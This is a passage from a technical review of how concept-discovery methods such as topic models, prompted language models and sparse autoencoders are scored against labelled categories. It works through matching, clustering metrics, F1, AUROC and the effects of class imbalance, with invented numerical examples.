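Removing small subcategories makes the negatives easier too. Some of the removed Wiki articles would have come from siblings of the tested categories, and without them a broad concept has fewer chances to apply to the wrong article. Leaving out rare categories can also hide weaknesses. For example, *TopicGPT* deletes any topic that it generates fewer than five times on Wiki or ten times on Bills. This keeps the list tidy but could delete a real subject with only a few documents, and a test on the five largest categories would not show this.

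### Duplicates in the training and test sets

A test set should contain only documents that weren't used in training. If a bill is in the training set and a copy of it is in the test set, the method can do well by matching the copy to the original. Removing duplicates before the split prevents this. The researcher also has to remove them before ranking the categories by size, since a bill introduced five times would otherwise count five times towards its subtopic.

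A filter for identical texts would remove exact copies but miss near-copies. When a member of Congress reintroduces a bill, for example, its summary may differ from the earlier one by only a date or a dollar amount. About 81% of the documents in Bills-5 are in the training set, so if the split is random and a test bill has one near-copy, the chance that the copy is in training would be about 81%. With the more even split in *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions*, it would be about 55%.

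The damage from repeated wording depends on how a method uses the training set. A method that learns from labels can associate the wording of a particular bill with the right answer. A topic model trained without labels benefits less, although the repetition could still lead it to form a topic around one bill that was reintroduced many times.

Movva and colleagues took more precautions with their other datasets. They kept any headline from appearing in both the training and test sets, after noting that separate experiments sometimes reused the same one. They also kept all the excerpts from a congressional speech in the same set. The equivalent for Bills would be to keep all versions of a bill in the same set. Splitting by date wouldn't be enough, because one version of a bill could fall before the date and another after it.

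Methods that search stored examples need a similar check. Balasubramanian and Feizi verified that the documents in HARP's database did not overlap with their test passages. The legal documents they added to improve its coverage of legislation also did not overlap with the test bills.

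## Matching discovered concepts to the labels and scoring the match

Discovered concepts rarely come in the same form as the labels. To compare the two, researchers may compare the method's whole grouping of documents with the human one, pair each concept with a category, compare names, or train a classifier on the features. The same output can get very different scores under these approaches, especially when its concepts are broader or narrower than the labels.

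### Comparing whole groupings

Scores that compare whole groupings require each document to be in exactly one group. LDA gives each document a mixture of topics, so Hoyle and colleagues assign the document to its most probable topic. A bill that is 40% about health and 35% about taxes then counts only as a health bill.

BERTopic leaves some documents without a topic, an average of 22% across four other collections that Lam and colleagues analysed. Treating these documents as one more group usually lowers the score, because they have little in common. Dropping them probably raises it, because the remaining documents are the easiest for BERTopic to group.

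Suppose a topic model sorts 12 Wikipedia articles into three topics. (The numbers are invented.)

| | *Simpsons* | Roads | Storms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Topic 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Topic 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Purity is the share of articles that carry the most common label in their topic. If n is the number of articles and nₖⱼ is the number in topic k with label j, then

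purity = (1/n) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ = (4 + 2 + 3) / 12 = 0.75

Inverse purity swaps the roles of topics and labels. It takes the largest topic within each label, which gives (4 + 3 + 3) / 12 = 0.83. The harmonic mean of the two is

2 × 0.75 × 0.83 / (0.75 + 0.83) = 0.79

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much an article's topic reveals about its label. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the uncertainty (in bits) about which group a random article belongs to, where p is each group's share of the articles. The labels have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their entropy is 1.5 bits. The topics have an entropy of 1.46 bits. Once the topic is known, the label is uncertain only for the half of the articles in topic 3, where it could equally well be roads or storms. That leaves 0.5 bits on average, so the mutual information I is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, and

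NMI = 2I / (H_topics + H_labels) = 2 / (1.46 + 1.5) = 0.68

The Rand index is the fraction of article pairs on which the two groupings agree. Of the 66 possible pairs, 13 share both a topic and a label and 36 share neither. The groupings therefore agree on 49 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.74. This figure overstates the match because most pairs fall into different groups under almost any grouping.

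The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. In the example, 22 pairs share a topic and 21 share a label, so about 22 × 21 / 66 = 7 pairs would share both by chance. The formula takes the average of 22 and 21 as the maximum, and

adjusted Rand index = (actual − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (13 − 7) / (21.5 − 7) = 0.41

The correction is important because useless groupings can score well without it. Putting each of the 12 articles in its own group would give a purity of 1 and an NMI of 0.59, but an adjusted Rand index of 0. Putting all 12 in one group would give a harmonic mean of 0.67, while NMI and the adjusted Rand index would both be 0. The adjusted Rand index is therefore the safest of these scores for comparing methods that return different numbers of topics.

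All of these scores give more weight to large categories. A Wiki subcategory with 11 articles hardly affects them, so a method could miss many small subcategories and still score well.

### Pairing concepts with categories

A document can fit several concepts written in words, or none, so researchers usually score the concepts one at a time. Movva and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini mark whether each of the 2,000 test documents fits each discovered concept, which takes 10,000 yes-or-no judgements for five concepts and 30,000 for fifteen.

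The next step is to match concepts to categories. Matching the best pair first, then the next best, can produce a lower total agreement than another set of pairs would. Suppose a "television" concept has an agreement of 0.60 with the *Simpsons* category and 0.55 with *30 Rock*, while an "animated comedy" concept has 0.50 and 0.10. This method would match "television" with *The Simpsons* and leave "animated comedy" with *30 Rock*, for a total of 0.70. The opposite pairing has a total of 1.05.

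The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total. It does so without trying every possibility, of which there are about 1.3 trillion for fifteen concepts and fifteen categories. The researcher then calculates F1 for each pair,

F1 = 2 × (documents both marked and labelled) / (documents marked + documents labelled)

and averages it over the pairs.

The matching also depends on how the researcher measures agreement. Zhong and colleagues use overlap, the number of documents that fit both the concept and the category. Movva and colleagues use the correlation between the marks and the labels. The difference matters when some concepts are much broader than others. In this invented test with 1,000 articles, the cells show the overlaps:

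| Concept | Roads (100 articles) | Storms (50 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| "is set in the United States" (500 marked) | 95 | 20 |
| "is about a New York highway" (60 marked) | 60 | 0 |

Matching on overlap pairs the broad concept with roads and the highway concept with storms, because the total overlap is 95 + 0, compared with 60 + 20 for the reverse pairing. The F1 scores are then 0.32 and 0, with a mean of 0.16. Matching on correlation pairs roads with the highway concept, which has a correlation of 0.76 with roads, compared with 0.30 for the broad concept. The mean F1 rises to 0.41, although the concepts and their marks haven't changed.

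If all the concepts apply to the same number of documents and all the categories are the same size, the two approaches always produce the same matching. They also tend to produce the same matching for a clustering method with groups of similar size. They are more likely to differ for a method like HypotheSAEs, whose concepts may apply to a handful of documents or to half the collection.

The researcher also has to decide how to score a method that returns fewer concepts than there are categories. One option is to give every unmatched category a score of zero. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that find recurring disinformation narratives. It matches names by embedding similarity and averages over the matched pairs only. Under this rule, a method can return one excellent concept and miss every other category without lowering its one-to-one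 score. Movva and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for exactly as many concepts as there are categories.

### Splitting and merging

A method may divide the documents sensibly but more finely or more coarsely than the labels do. Suppose two features each pick out a different half of a category and nothing else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. One-to-one matching uses only one of them, so the category scores 0.67 even though the two features together cover it perfectly.

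Suppose one feature covers two categories of 100 documents each. Its precision for either category is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is again 0.67. If the researcher matches the feature to both categories, the mean F1 is 0.67. Under one-to-one matching, the feature can be matched to only one category. If no other feature fits the other category, that category scores 0 and the mean drops to 0.33.

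Scores fall as a category is split among more features. A category split equally among k features gets an F1 of 2/(k + 1), which is only 0.18 for ten features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that features become sparser and more specific as the dictionary grows, so large SAEs are particularly prone to this splitting.

The next table compares the scores on a collection with four categories of 100 documents each. The middle column shows a method that splits one category in half and gets the other three exactly right. The last column shows a method that merges two categories and gets the other two right.

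| Score | One category split | Two categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Inverse purity | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| NMI | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Mean F1, concepts reusable | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Mean F1, one-to-one | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Splitting leaves purity unchanged, and merging leaves inverse purity unchanged. The other scores drop in both cases, but merging lowers them more, partly because it affects 200 documents and the split only 100. The gap is largest for one-to-one F1 because merging leaves a whole category with a score of zero.

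The middle column applies when the method is allowed to return five concepts. If the limit is four, the two halves take up two places, leaving another category without a concept. The one-to-one mean then falls to 0.67, the same as for merging. BERTopic's overlapping highway concepts had this effect on Wiki-5.

Zhong and colleagues report a real case of merging from DBPedia, where their method returned "a specific species of plant or animal". The "plant" and "animal" categories each cover about 7% of the documents, and the merged concept covers 14%. In the paper's table of examples, each category is matched to the concept with the best F1, even if another category has the same match. Both categories are therefore matched to the merged concept, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.65. Under the one-to-one matching that the paper describes for its main clustering scores, only one of them could be matched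 to it.

Allowing a discovered concept to match more than one label is sometimes reasonable. In other experiments, Zhong and colleagues deliberately ask for fewer concepts than there are categories. If every text is in English, German, Spanish or French, for example, concepts for three of the languages are enough to identify the fourth by elimination. One-to-one matching would leave the fourth language without a matching concept.

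A separate count of merged categories would make either kind of score easier to interpret. Upravitelev and colleagues find the most similar generated label for each reference narrative, then subtract the number of different labels used from the number of narratives. Three narratives matched to the same label add 2 to the count. The "plant or animal" concept would add 1. The count can't be zero when a method returns fewer labels than there are narratives, so it works best for comparing methods that return at least that many.

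### Comparing names

To score names separately from F1, Zhong and colleagues ask GPT-4 whether the two names in each matched pair are similar in meaning, related or irrelevant, and score the answers 1, 0.5 and 0. Movva and colleagues use the same scale with GPT-4o, but ask five times for each pair and average the answers to make the rating more stable.

The middle rating, 0.5, covers very different relationships. On DBPedia, it was given both to the pair "artist" and "music", which had an F1 score of 0.37, and to the pair "politics" and "a political figure", which had an F1 score of 0.96. On Wiki-5, an overly broad concept (historical battles) and an overly narrow one (New York State routes) also both scored 0.5. A researcher who sees only the average rating can't tell these cases apart.

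Lam and colleagues measure coverage as the share of reference topics that GPT-3.5 matches with a generated concept. GPT-3.5 compares only the names and matches each topic with at most one concept.

Splitting a topic into several concepts doesn't affect coverage as long as one of them has a name that matches the topic. For the Wiki topic of video games, LLooM returned "Video Game Discussion", "Game Setting" and "Character Design", and only one of these had to match. Extra concepts don't lower coverage either, so a method can improve its chances by returning a longer list.

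The scoring may also fail to penalize merging two topics into one concept. The instruction limits each topic to one concept, but Lam and colleagues don't describe a rule against matching one concept with two topics. GPT-4 produced the concept "Artistic Works", whose definition fitted both "music" and "art and architecture". Lam and colleagues noticed this failure by reading the outputs.

To check the automatic matching, Lam and colleagues matched the names by hand for 16 of their 80 runs. The manual and automatic coverage scores differed by 0.07 on average, which is about one of the 15 Wiki topics or two of the 28 Bills topics. Averaging over the ten runs for each method should cancel much of the random error but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for concepts that repeat words from the label. On Wiki, the averages for LLooM and the two GPT-4 models were within 0.02, too close to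 rank them.

### Training a classifier on the features

A researcher can avoid matching by testing whether the discovered features, taken together, predict the labels. *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* does this for Bills. Its system, Instruct-LF, has a language model describe properties of each document, then groups the properties that tend to occur together. Each group is a factor, and each bill gets a value for every factor. A classifier learns to predict a bill's label from these values. The paper's reasoning is that there is no obvious direct way to measure whether the factors are informative, but useful factors should help with a practical task.

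Splitting a category does little harm here, because a classifier can add the two halves together. Merging categories does more harm. If a single factor covers both health and education bills and no other factor separates them, the classifier can only guess which label applies.

But a high score doesn't show that any individual factor corresponds to a concept. A researcher could replace the factors with the same number of random mixtures of them, from which the original values could still be calculated. A linear classifier could learn to undo the mixing and predict just as well, although no single mixture would mean anything to a reader. The paper partly addresses this problem with human ratings of the factors.

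Movva and colleagues also fit a logistic regression that predicts the merged label from all of a method's concepts, and report its AUROC. Concepts that are predictive but match no category count toward this score. The score also doesn't show whether a concept merges several categories, because the positives from every category have the same label. One concept that covered exactly the five categories of Wiki-5 would get a perfect AUROC without separating any of them. Movva and colleagues found that the method of Zhong and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.77 on Wiki-15 but a mean F1 of only 0.16.

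### Choosing the best of thousands of features

An SAE has so many features that some will match a category by chance. These chance matches inflate the score if the researcher uses the same labels to choose the best feature and to score it.

Gao and colleagues test SAEs on 61 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they train a separate classifier on every feature and keep the lowest loss:

minᵢ,w,b −E[y log σ(wzᵢ + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))]

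Here y is the label (0 or 1) and zᵢ is the value of feature i before the SAE sets the weaker features to zero. σ turns the result into a probability, and each feature has its own trained w and b. The largest SAE in the paper has 16 million features, so the minimum can be over millions of candidates.

A rough calculation shows how much luck can contribute. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features with random values unrelated to the labels. Each feature's AUROC should be about 0.5, with a standard deviation of

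√((P + N + 1) / (12PN))

for P positives and N negatives. The best of 10,000 features will typically be about 3.85 standard deviations above the average. An average Wiki-5 category has 59 positives and 1,941 negatives in the test set, so the best random feature would have an AUROC of about 0.65. With 17 positives, which is what a subcategory of 100 articles would provide, it would be about 0.77. On new documents, the same features would drop back to about 0.5.

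The solution is to choose the feature on one set of labelled documents and score it on another, as Movva and colleagues do. Their matching step does use the test labels, but each category has only five or fifteen candidates, so chance is unlikely to inflate the score much.

Luck can also distort comparisons between SAEs, because a larger dictionary has more features that could match a label by chance. Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs generally had a lower loss on the 61 tasks. Some of that improvement could come from the extra features if the same labels were used to choose and score them. But the loss also fell during training, while the dictionary size stayed the same. Luck would not easily explain that, so the SAEs were probably learning features closer to the labelled concepts.

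### Errors by the marking model

Mistakes by the marking model can lower the F1 score of even a perfect concept. For the *Simpsons* category, HypotheSAEs returned "is about episodes of The Simpsons television show". This matches the category's meaning exactly, but its F1 was 0.92, so the missing 0.08 must come from errors in the marking or the labels.

Bills are harder to mark. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classify congressional bills by title. The models chose from the 21 major policy topics and a category for private bills, which benefit particular people. Given only the topic names and one title at a time, GPT-4o agreed with the human coders on 69% of bills. Adding definitions based on the official codebook to the prompt raised agreement to 75%. The best result for either model in any set-up was 78%.

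These figures suggest an upper limit on scores in discovery tests. Even if a method found every topic and described it exactly as the codebook does, a model like GPT-4o might still disagree with the labels on about a quarter of the bills. When GPT-4o was given the codebook's definitions, its F1 ranged from 0.60 for law and crime to 0.86 for foreign trade, excluding the very rare topic of culture. A discovered concept that scored 0.60 for law and crime might therefore have reached the limit for that topic.

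Human coders agree on about 95% of primary topics, so unreliable labels probably explain only a small part of the gap. Some errors come from conventions that can't be inferred from a topic's name. For example, the codebook puts abortion under civil rights, but the models often chose health. Giving GPT-4o the definitions raised its recall for civil rights as a whole from 0.48 to 0.64. A discovery method has no access to such conventions, so even a concept with the right name usually won't follow them.

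The ceiling may be somewhat different for the Wiki and Bills tests. A summary contains more information than a title, which should make marking easier. The models in this experiment were limited to one topic per bill, whereas a marking model gives a yes or no for each concept and can mark a bill for several. That could raise recall but also produce more false alarms, which especially hurt scores for rare categories. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but many published scores depend on older or smaller ones. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Zhong and colleagues used Flan-T5-XL, an older and much smaller model. F1 scores from two papers may therefore differ just because different models did the marking.

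Researchers can measure the ceiling on a discovered concept's score by giving the marking model the reference category's name and definition instead, and scoring its marks the same way. For example, if the model gets an F1 of 0.65 with the discovered concept and 0.70 with the official definition, the concept accounts for little of the shortfall from a perfect score. If the official definition gets 0.95, the concept accounts for most of it.

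## How class imbalance changes the scores

The average Wiki-5 category covers about 3% of the articles, so a test of that category has about 33 negatives for every positive. This imbalance affects some scores far more than others. A method's F1 can fall only because a category is rarer, and a method that has learned nothing can reach 97% accuracy.

### One detector on three test sets

Three quantities determine a detector's precision. The prevalence p is the share of documents that are positive. The true positive rate t is the share of positives that the detector flags, which is the same as recall. The false positive rate f is the share of negatives that it flags. As a share of all documents, the correct flags are pt and the false alarms are (1 − p)f, so

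precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Combining this with the recall t gives

F1 = 2pt / (p + pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. The table shows its results on three invented test sets of 2,000 documents.

| Prevalence | Positives found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 of 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.925 |
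| 15% | 270 of 300 | 85 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 18 of 20 | 99 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

The detector has the same error rates in all three tests. But when only 20 of the 2,000 documents are positive, it wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980, or 99 documents, which is more than five times the number it flags correctly.

AUROC stays the same because it compares one positive with one negative at a time, however many of each there are. This detector outputs only yes or no, so it ranks a pair correctly when it flags only the positive, and it ties when it gives both the same answer. If ties count as half, the AUROC is (1 + t − f)/2, which doesn't depend on p.

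Accuracy misleadingly rises slightly as positives become rarer, because the detector correctly classifies 95% of negatives but only 90% of positives. At 1% prevalence, the detector is 95% accurate, but it would be 99% accurate if it never flagged anything.

### What trivial methods score

A score is easier to interpret next to the score of a method that ignores the text. If p is the share of documents that are positive, always answering "no" is right about only the negatives, so its accuracy is 1 − p. Always answering "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Flagging a random share q of the documents gives an expected F1 of about 2pq/(p + q), which is highest when q is 1, the same as always answering "yes".

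| Target | Prevalence | Accuracy of always "no" | F1 of always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-5, merged label | 14.8% | 85% | 0.26 |
| Wiki-15, merged label | 35.0% | 65% | 0.52 |
| Bills-5, merged label | 24.2% | 76% | 0.39 |
| Wiki-5, average category | 3.0% | 97% | 0.06 |
| Wiki-15, average category | 2.3% | 98% | 0.05 |
| Bills-5, average category | 4.8% | 95% | 0.09 |

Movva and colleagues report F1 for single categories and AUROC for the merged label, so the two scores are affected by different class imbalances. The mean F1 of HypotheSAEs on Wiki-15 is 0.47, compared with 0.05 for always answering "yes" on single categories. The 0.52 baseline is for the merged label and doesn't apply here. Even the method of Zhong and colleagues, with a mean F1 of 0.16 on the same test, scored about three times as high as always answering "yes".

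*Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection* (2020) shows how much prevalence can influence F1 in the detection of action units, which are coded facial movements. It includes a control that marks every unit as present. The control's F1 scores had an average correlation of 0.99 with how common the units were, as the formula would predict. The F1 scores of two trained networks followed the same trend, so a table of their results would largely show which movements were common.

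Average precision has a similar baseline. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the documents by score, computes the precision down to each positive, and averages these values. In a random ranking, about a share p of the documents in any stretch of the list are positive, so the precision at each point and the average are also about p. An average precision of 0.30 would be twice the chance level for the merged Wiki-5 label but ten times that for one of its categories. The chance level of AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

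### How much rarity explains in the HypotheSAEs results

The mean F1 of HypotheSAEs falls from 0.58 on Wiki-5 to 0.47 on Wiki-15. The average category also becomes rarer, from 2.96% of articles to 2.33%. Movva and colleagues don't report recall or false positive rates for these tests, so the calculation below uses the formula to estimate roughly how much of the drop in F1 this rarity could explain.

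If each concept flags 90% of the documents in its category, an F1 of 0.58 at a prevalence of 2.96% means it also flags 3.7% of the other documents. With the same two rates, its F1 at a prevalence of 2.33% would be 0.52, so the lower prevalence alone would account for 0.06 of the 0.11 drop. Repeating the calculation for each of the five Wiki-5 scores, which range from 0.36 to 0.92, gives an average drop of 0.04. The *Simpsons* concept, for example, has so few false positives that lower prevalence barely affects its score.

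On these assumptions, rarity explains roughly 40% to 50% of the fall. The rest could come from having to find three times as many concepts, or from rare concepts being harder to discover. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) provides some evidence for the second explanation from experiments on images of coloured shapes. When the researchers removed more of the red objects, the concepts their method discovered became less similar to the true ones on average. The formula for precision can't explain this decline, because the similarity measure compares directions in a model's representation.

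By the same calculation, the difference between HypotheSAEs' scores on Bills-5 (0.67) and Wiki-5 (0.58) could be due entirely to prevalence, rather than to bills being easier than Wikipedia articles. The average Bills-5 category is more common, at 4.8% of documents. If the Wiki-5 categories became that common and the five concepts kept their error rates, their mean F1 would also be 0.67.

For the merged label, HypotheSAEs has an AUROC of 0.84 on both Wiki-5 and Wiki-15. This is consistent with the fall in F1 because prevalence has no direct effect on AUROC, and the merged label doesn't penalise a concept for covering two of the merged categories at once.

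### Sampling error with 59 positives

Movva and colleagues scored each concept on 2,000 held-out documents, which contain about 59 positives for an average Wiki-5 category. If the true recall is t and there are P positives, the standard error of the measured recall is

√(t(1 − t)/P)

With a true recall of 0.9 and 59 positives, the standard error is 0.04, so the measured recall would usually fall between about 0.82 and 0.98. With a true recall of 0.5, the range would be 0.37 to 0.63. A subcategory of 100 articles would have about 17 positives in the test set, which raises the standard error at a recall of 0.9 to 0.07.

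F1 is also uncertain because the number of false alarms varies. For a concept with a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.58, the standard error of F1 is about 0.04. Averaging over five categories reduces it to about 0.02. The gap on Wiki-5 between HypotheSAEs (0.58) and BERTopic (0.48) is therefore too large for the choice of test documents to explain. On Bills-5, the scores are 0.67 and 0.65, and a different sample of bills could easily reverse the order.

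These estimates leave out another source of variation. Training the SAE again or asking the language model for new names could produce different concepts, and a larger test set would not reduce this variation. To measure it, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure.

Measuring a recall of 0.9 to within 0.05 would take about 140 positives. At the prevalence of an average Wiki-5 category, a random test set would need roughly 4,700 articles to contain that many. A smaller test set can keep every available positive and only a random sample of the negatives. The researcher measures t and f on this set, then puts them into the formula with the prevalence of the full corpus to get the precision.

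### Averaging over categories or documents

A study with many categories usually reports one average F1, calculated in one of two main ways. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the categories' F1 scores, so every category counts equally. Micro-F1 is a single F1 calculated from the pooled correct flags, false alarms and misses of all categories, so large categories count more.

Suppose one category has 1,000 documents and a method flags 1,000, 900 of them correctly. Another has 10 documents and the method flags 10, one of them correctly. The F1 scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so macro-F1 is 0.5, while micro-F1 is 0.89 because the small category hardly affects the totals. When every document has one label and the method assigns it one topic, micro-F1 is the same as accuracy.

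The choice between micro-F1 and macro-F1 can change which method scores higher. *Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026) compared ordinary LDA, which counts words, with a version that counts SAE features. On a collection of Reuters news stories with 47 topics of very unequal size, ordinary LDA had the higher micro-F1 (0.345 against 0.319), but the SAE version had the higher macro-F1 (0.209 against 0.202). Joh and Yu suggest that SAE features help with rare topics that share few words with the common ones. However, the macro-F1 gap is small, and the SAE version scored higher on both measures on two more balanced collections.

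A third option is weighted F1, which Gunes and colleagues use to compare prompts for classifying bill titles. It averages the F1 scores of all topics, weighting each by the number of titles in that topic. A prompt could therefore do much worse on a rare topic such as culture with almost no effect on the result. Movva and colleagues use the plain mean, but only over the largest categories.

Purity has the same bias towards large categories. On the full Wiki corpus, a method could group the 69 large subcategories perfectly, scatter the articles from the 210 small ones among them, and still have a purity of at least 0.84.

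The Rand index gives even more weight to large categories because it counts pairs of documents. A category with n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a category four times as large contains about 16 times as many pairs. In the filtered Bills corpus, the five largest subtopics hold 24% of the bills. If those five were all one size and the other 65 were all a smaller size, the five would contain 57% of the pairs that share a label. The adjusted Rand index also counts pairs, so large categories dominate it too.

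### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall curves

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to AUROC when positives are rare. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and average precision is a common way to estimate the area under it. *VAE-Inf* (2026) gives the usual argument, that the abundant negatives can dominate AUROC and hide large changes in how well a method finds the rare class. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for a narrower reason. It aims to limit the share of flagged documents that are false alarms, while AUROC depends on the share of negatives that are flagged. For example, the detector at 1% prevalence flagged only 5% of negatives, but 85% of its flags were wrong.

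McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is the wrong basis for choosing between the two. They show that both can be written as an average over the scores s of the positives, each used in turn as the threshold:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(s)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(s) / share of all documents scoring above s]

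FPR(s) is the false positive rate at that threshold. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − p, the two scores differ only in that AUPRC divides by the share of documents above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC much more than one further down, while AUROC gives both the same weight.

Suppose a ranking of 100 documents has positives in places 2 and 51. Its AUROC is 0.745 and its average precision is 0.27. Moving the first positive up to place 1 raises the AUROC to 0.750 and nearly doubles the average precision, to 0.52. If the second positive moves from place 51 to 50 instead, the AUROC rises by the same amount but the average precision stays at 0.27.

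McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, because there is then no reason to value fixing one mistake over fixing another. They recommend AUPRC for tasks such as information retrieval, where people only look at the top results and false alarms are a serious problem. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

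They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups with a higher prevalence. In a simulation with two groups, 5% of one and 1% of the other were positive. Repeatedly choosing changes that raised the overall AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing changes by AUROC improved both. The effect was mild on four real datasets. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew with the difference in prevalence. A merged label could create the same problem if researchers used average precision to choose an SAE, because categories whose positives are concentrated near the top of the ranking would have the most influence.

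Medical researchers have also defended AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" for rare events. It attributes the lower values of AUPRC to the two scores measuring different things. This is mathematically correct, and an AUROC of 0.925 accurately describes the detector in all three test sets. However, that score does not guarantee that most flagged documents will be positive.

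### Sanity checks for scores of feature descriptions

In concept discovery, a score also has to distinguish a correct description from one that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this. They took units in neural networks and the labels of the concept that best described each unit, then changed the labels in two ways that should both lower a good score. In one test, they randomly removed half of the concept's positive labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad.

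A score passed if it dropped noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in eight experimental settings with image and language models and in simulations of ideal units. Only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC and intersection over union, which always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1. Accuracy failed both tests. AUROC usually detected missing labels but detected extra labels for only 59% of the real units.

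Imbalance explains most of the failures. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of documents, and a description fits all of those plus an equal number of others. The description's precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67 however rare the feature is. Its false positive rate is p/(1 − p), so its AUROC is

1 − p / (2(1 − p))

Suppose a description matches every document on which a feature is active and an equal number on which it is not, so it is twice as broad as it should be. Its AUROC is 0.875 if the feature is active on 20% of documents, 0.995 at 1% and 0.9995 at 0.1%. For a rare feature, this is almost the same as the AUROC of a correct description, which is 1.

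The two papers address different problems, so this need not conflict with the advice to use AUROC for general comparisons. McDermott and colleagues compare models that predict the same label. Oikarinen and colleagues compare descriptions of different breadth for the same unit, which is closer to what a discovery test has to do. They also checked how well each score identified the right description for units whose function was known. Correlation did best at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.77 for AUROC. This supports Movva and colleagues' decision to pair concepts with categories by correlation.

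Balancing the sample can make a good score fail. Correlation passed both tests on uniformly sampled inputs, but when half of the inputs were chosen for their high activation, it detected extra labels for only 60% of units. Such samples contain too few ordinary documents to show that a description fits many of them.

Researchers often use balanced samples to check the names of SAE features. Joh and Yu have a language model predict from a feature's name whether the feature is active on each of 60 documents, half of them active, and accept names with an F1 of at least 0.8. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on this test. A name would reach 0.8 if the model answered "yes" for 80% of the active documents and 20% of the inactive ones. If the feature were active in 1% of the whole collection, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.07 across that collection. One of their SAEs has 8,192 features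 and uses at most 16 per document, so its average feature is active in no more than 0.2% of documents.

A balanced sample can also favour the wrong name. Suppose a broad name fits 95% of active documents and 15% of inactive ones, while a narrower name fits 75% and 2%. The broad name has the higher F1 on a balanced sample, 0.90 against 0.85. When only 3% of documents are active, its F1 is 0.28 and the narrower name's is 0.63. HypotheSAEs similarly chooses among three candidate names using 100 positives and 100 negatives, but its negatives are weakly activating documents, which probably reveal overly broad names better than random documents would.

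### Imbalance in the training data

Imbalance can also affect what a method learns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features improve probes trained on imbalanced classes. They hoped that features close to human concepts would help a probe learn from few examples of one class. For each of their 113 tasks, they trained probes at 19 class ratios, from 5% to 95% positive.

At each ratio, they imitated a researcher choosing among several tools. They trained five ordinary kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and chose the one with the best AUROC on validation data. They then repeated the choice with SAE probes included among the options and compared the two chosen probes on test data. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the classes.

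Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve scores on average at any class ratio. SAE probes did best on the validation data more often when the classes were very unequal, but this advantage didn't carry over to the test data. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, showed the same lack of improvement. This is good evidence that SAE features don't generally make rare concepts easier to detect, but the tasks supply the labels, so they don't test discovery.

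The experiment measured AUROC, which shows how imbalance affected the probes' ranking of documents but not how many false alarms they would produce. A probe with the error rates of the detector above would have an AUROC of 0.925 at 5% prevalence, and slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong. Scores for individual tasks may also be noisy when positives are rarest, because the smallest test sets had 100 examples, which would include only five positives at a 5% ratio. Averaging over 113 tasks reduces this noise.

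### Which scores to report together

The most useful figures to publish for each category are the numbers of positives, negatives, correct flags and false alarms. Readers can use these counts to calculate every yes-or-no score in this section and its sampling error. They can also recalculate F1 at a common prevalence before comparing two corpora.

Precision and recall should appear next to F1 because a concept that is too broad can have the same F1 as one that is too narrow. On Wiki-5, HypotheSAEs had an F1 of 0.36 for its battles concept, which is too broad, and 0.39 for its rock band concept, which is mostly too narrow. The same table should include the F1 of always answering "yes", calculated separately for each category.

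AUROC and average precision are worth reporting together for features with graded values. AUROC allows comparisons between categories of different sizes, and average precision shows whether the top-ranked examples include few enough false positives for someone to name the feature from them. For a whole set of categories, macro-F1 shows whether a method finds the small ones, and micro-F1 shows how much of the collection it categorizes correctly.

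## Results for topic models and prompted language models

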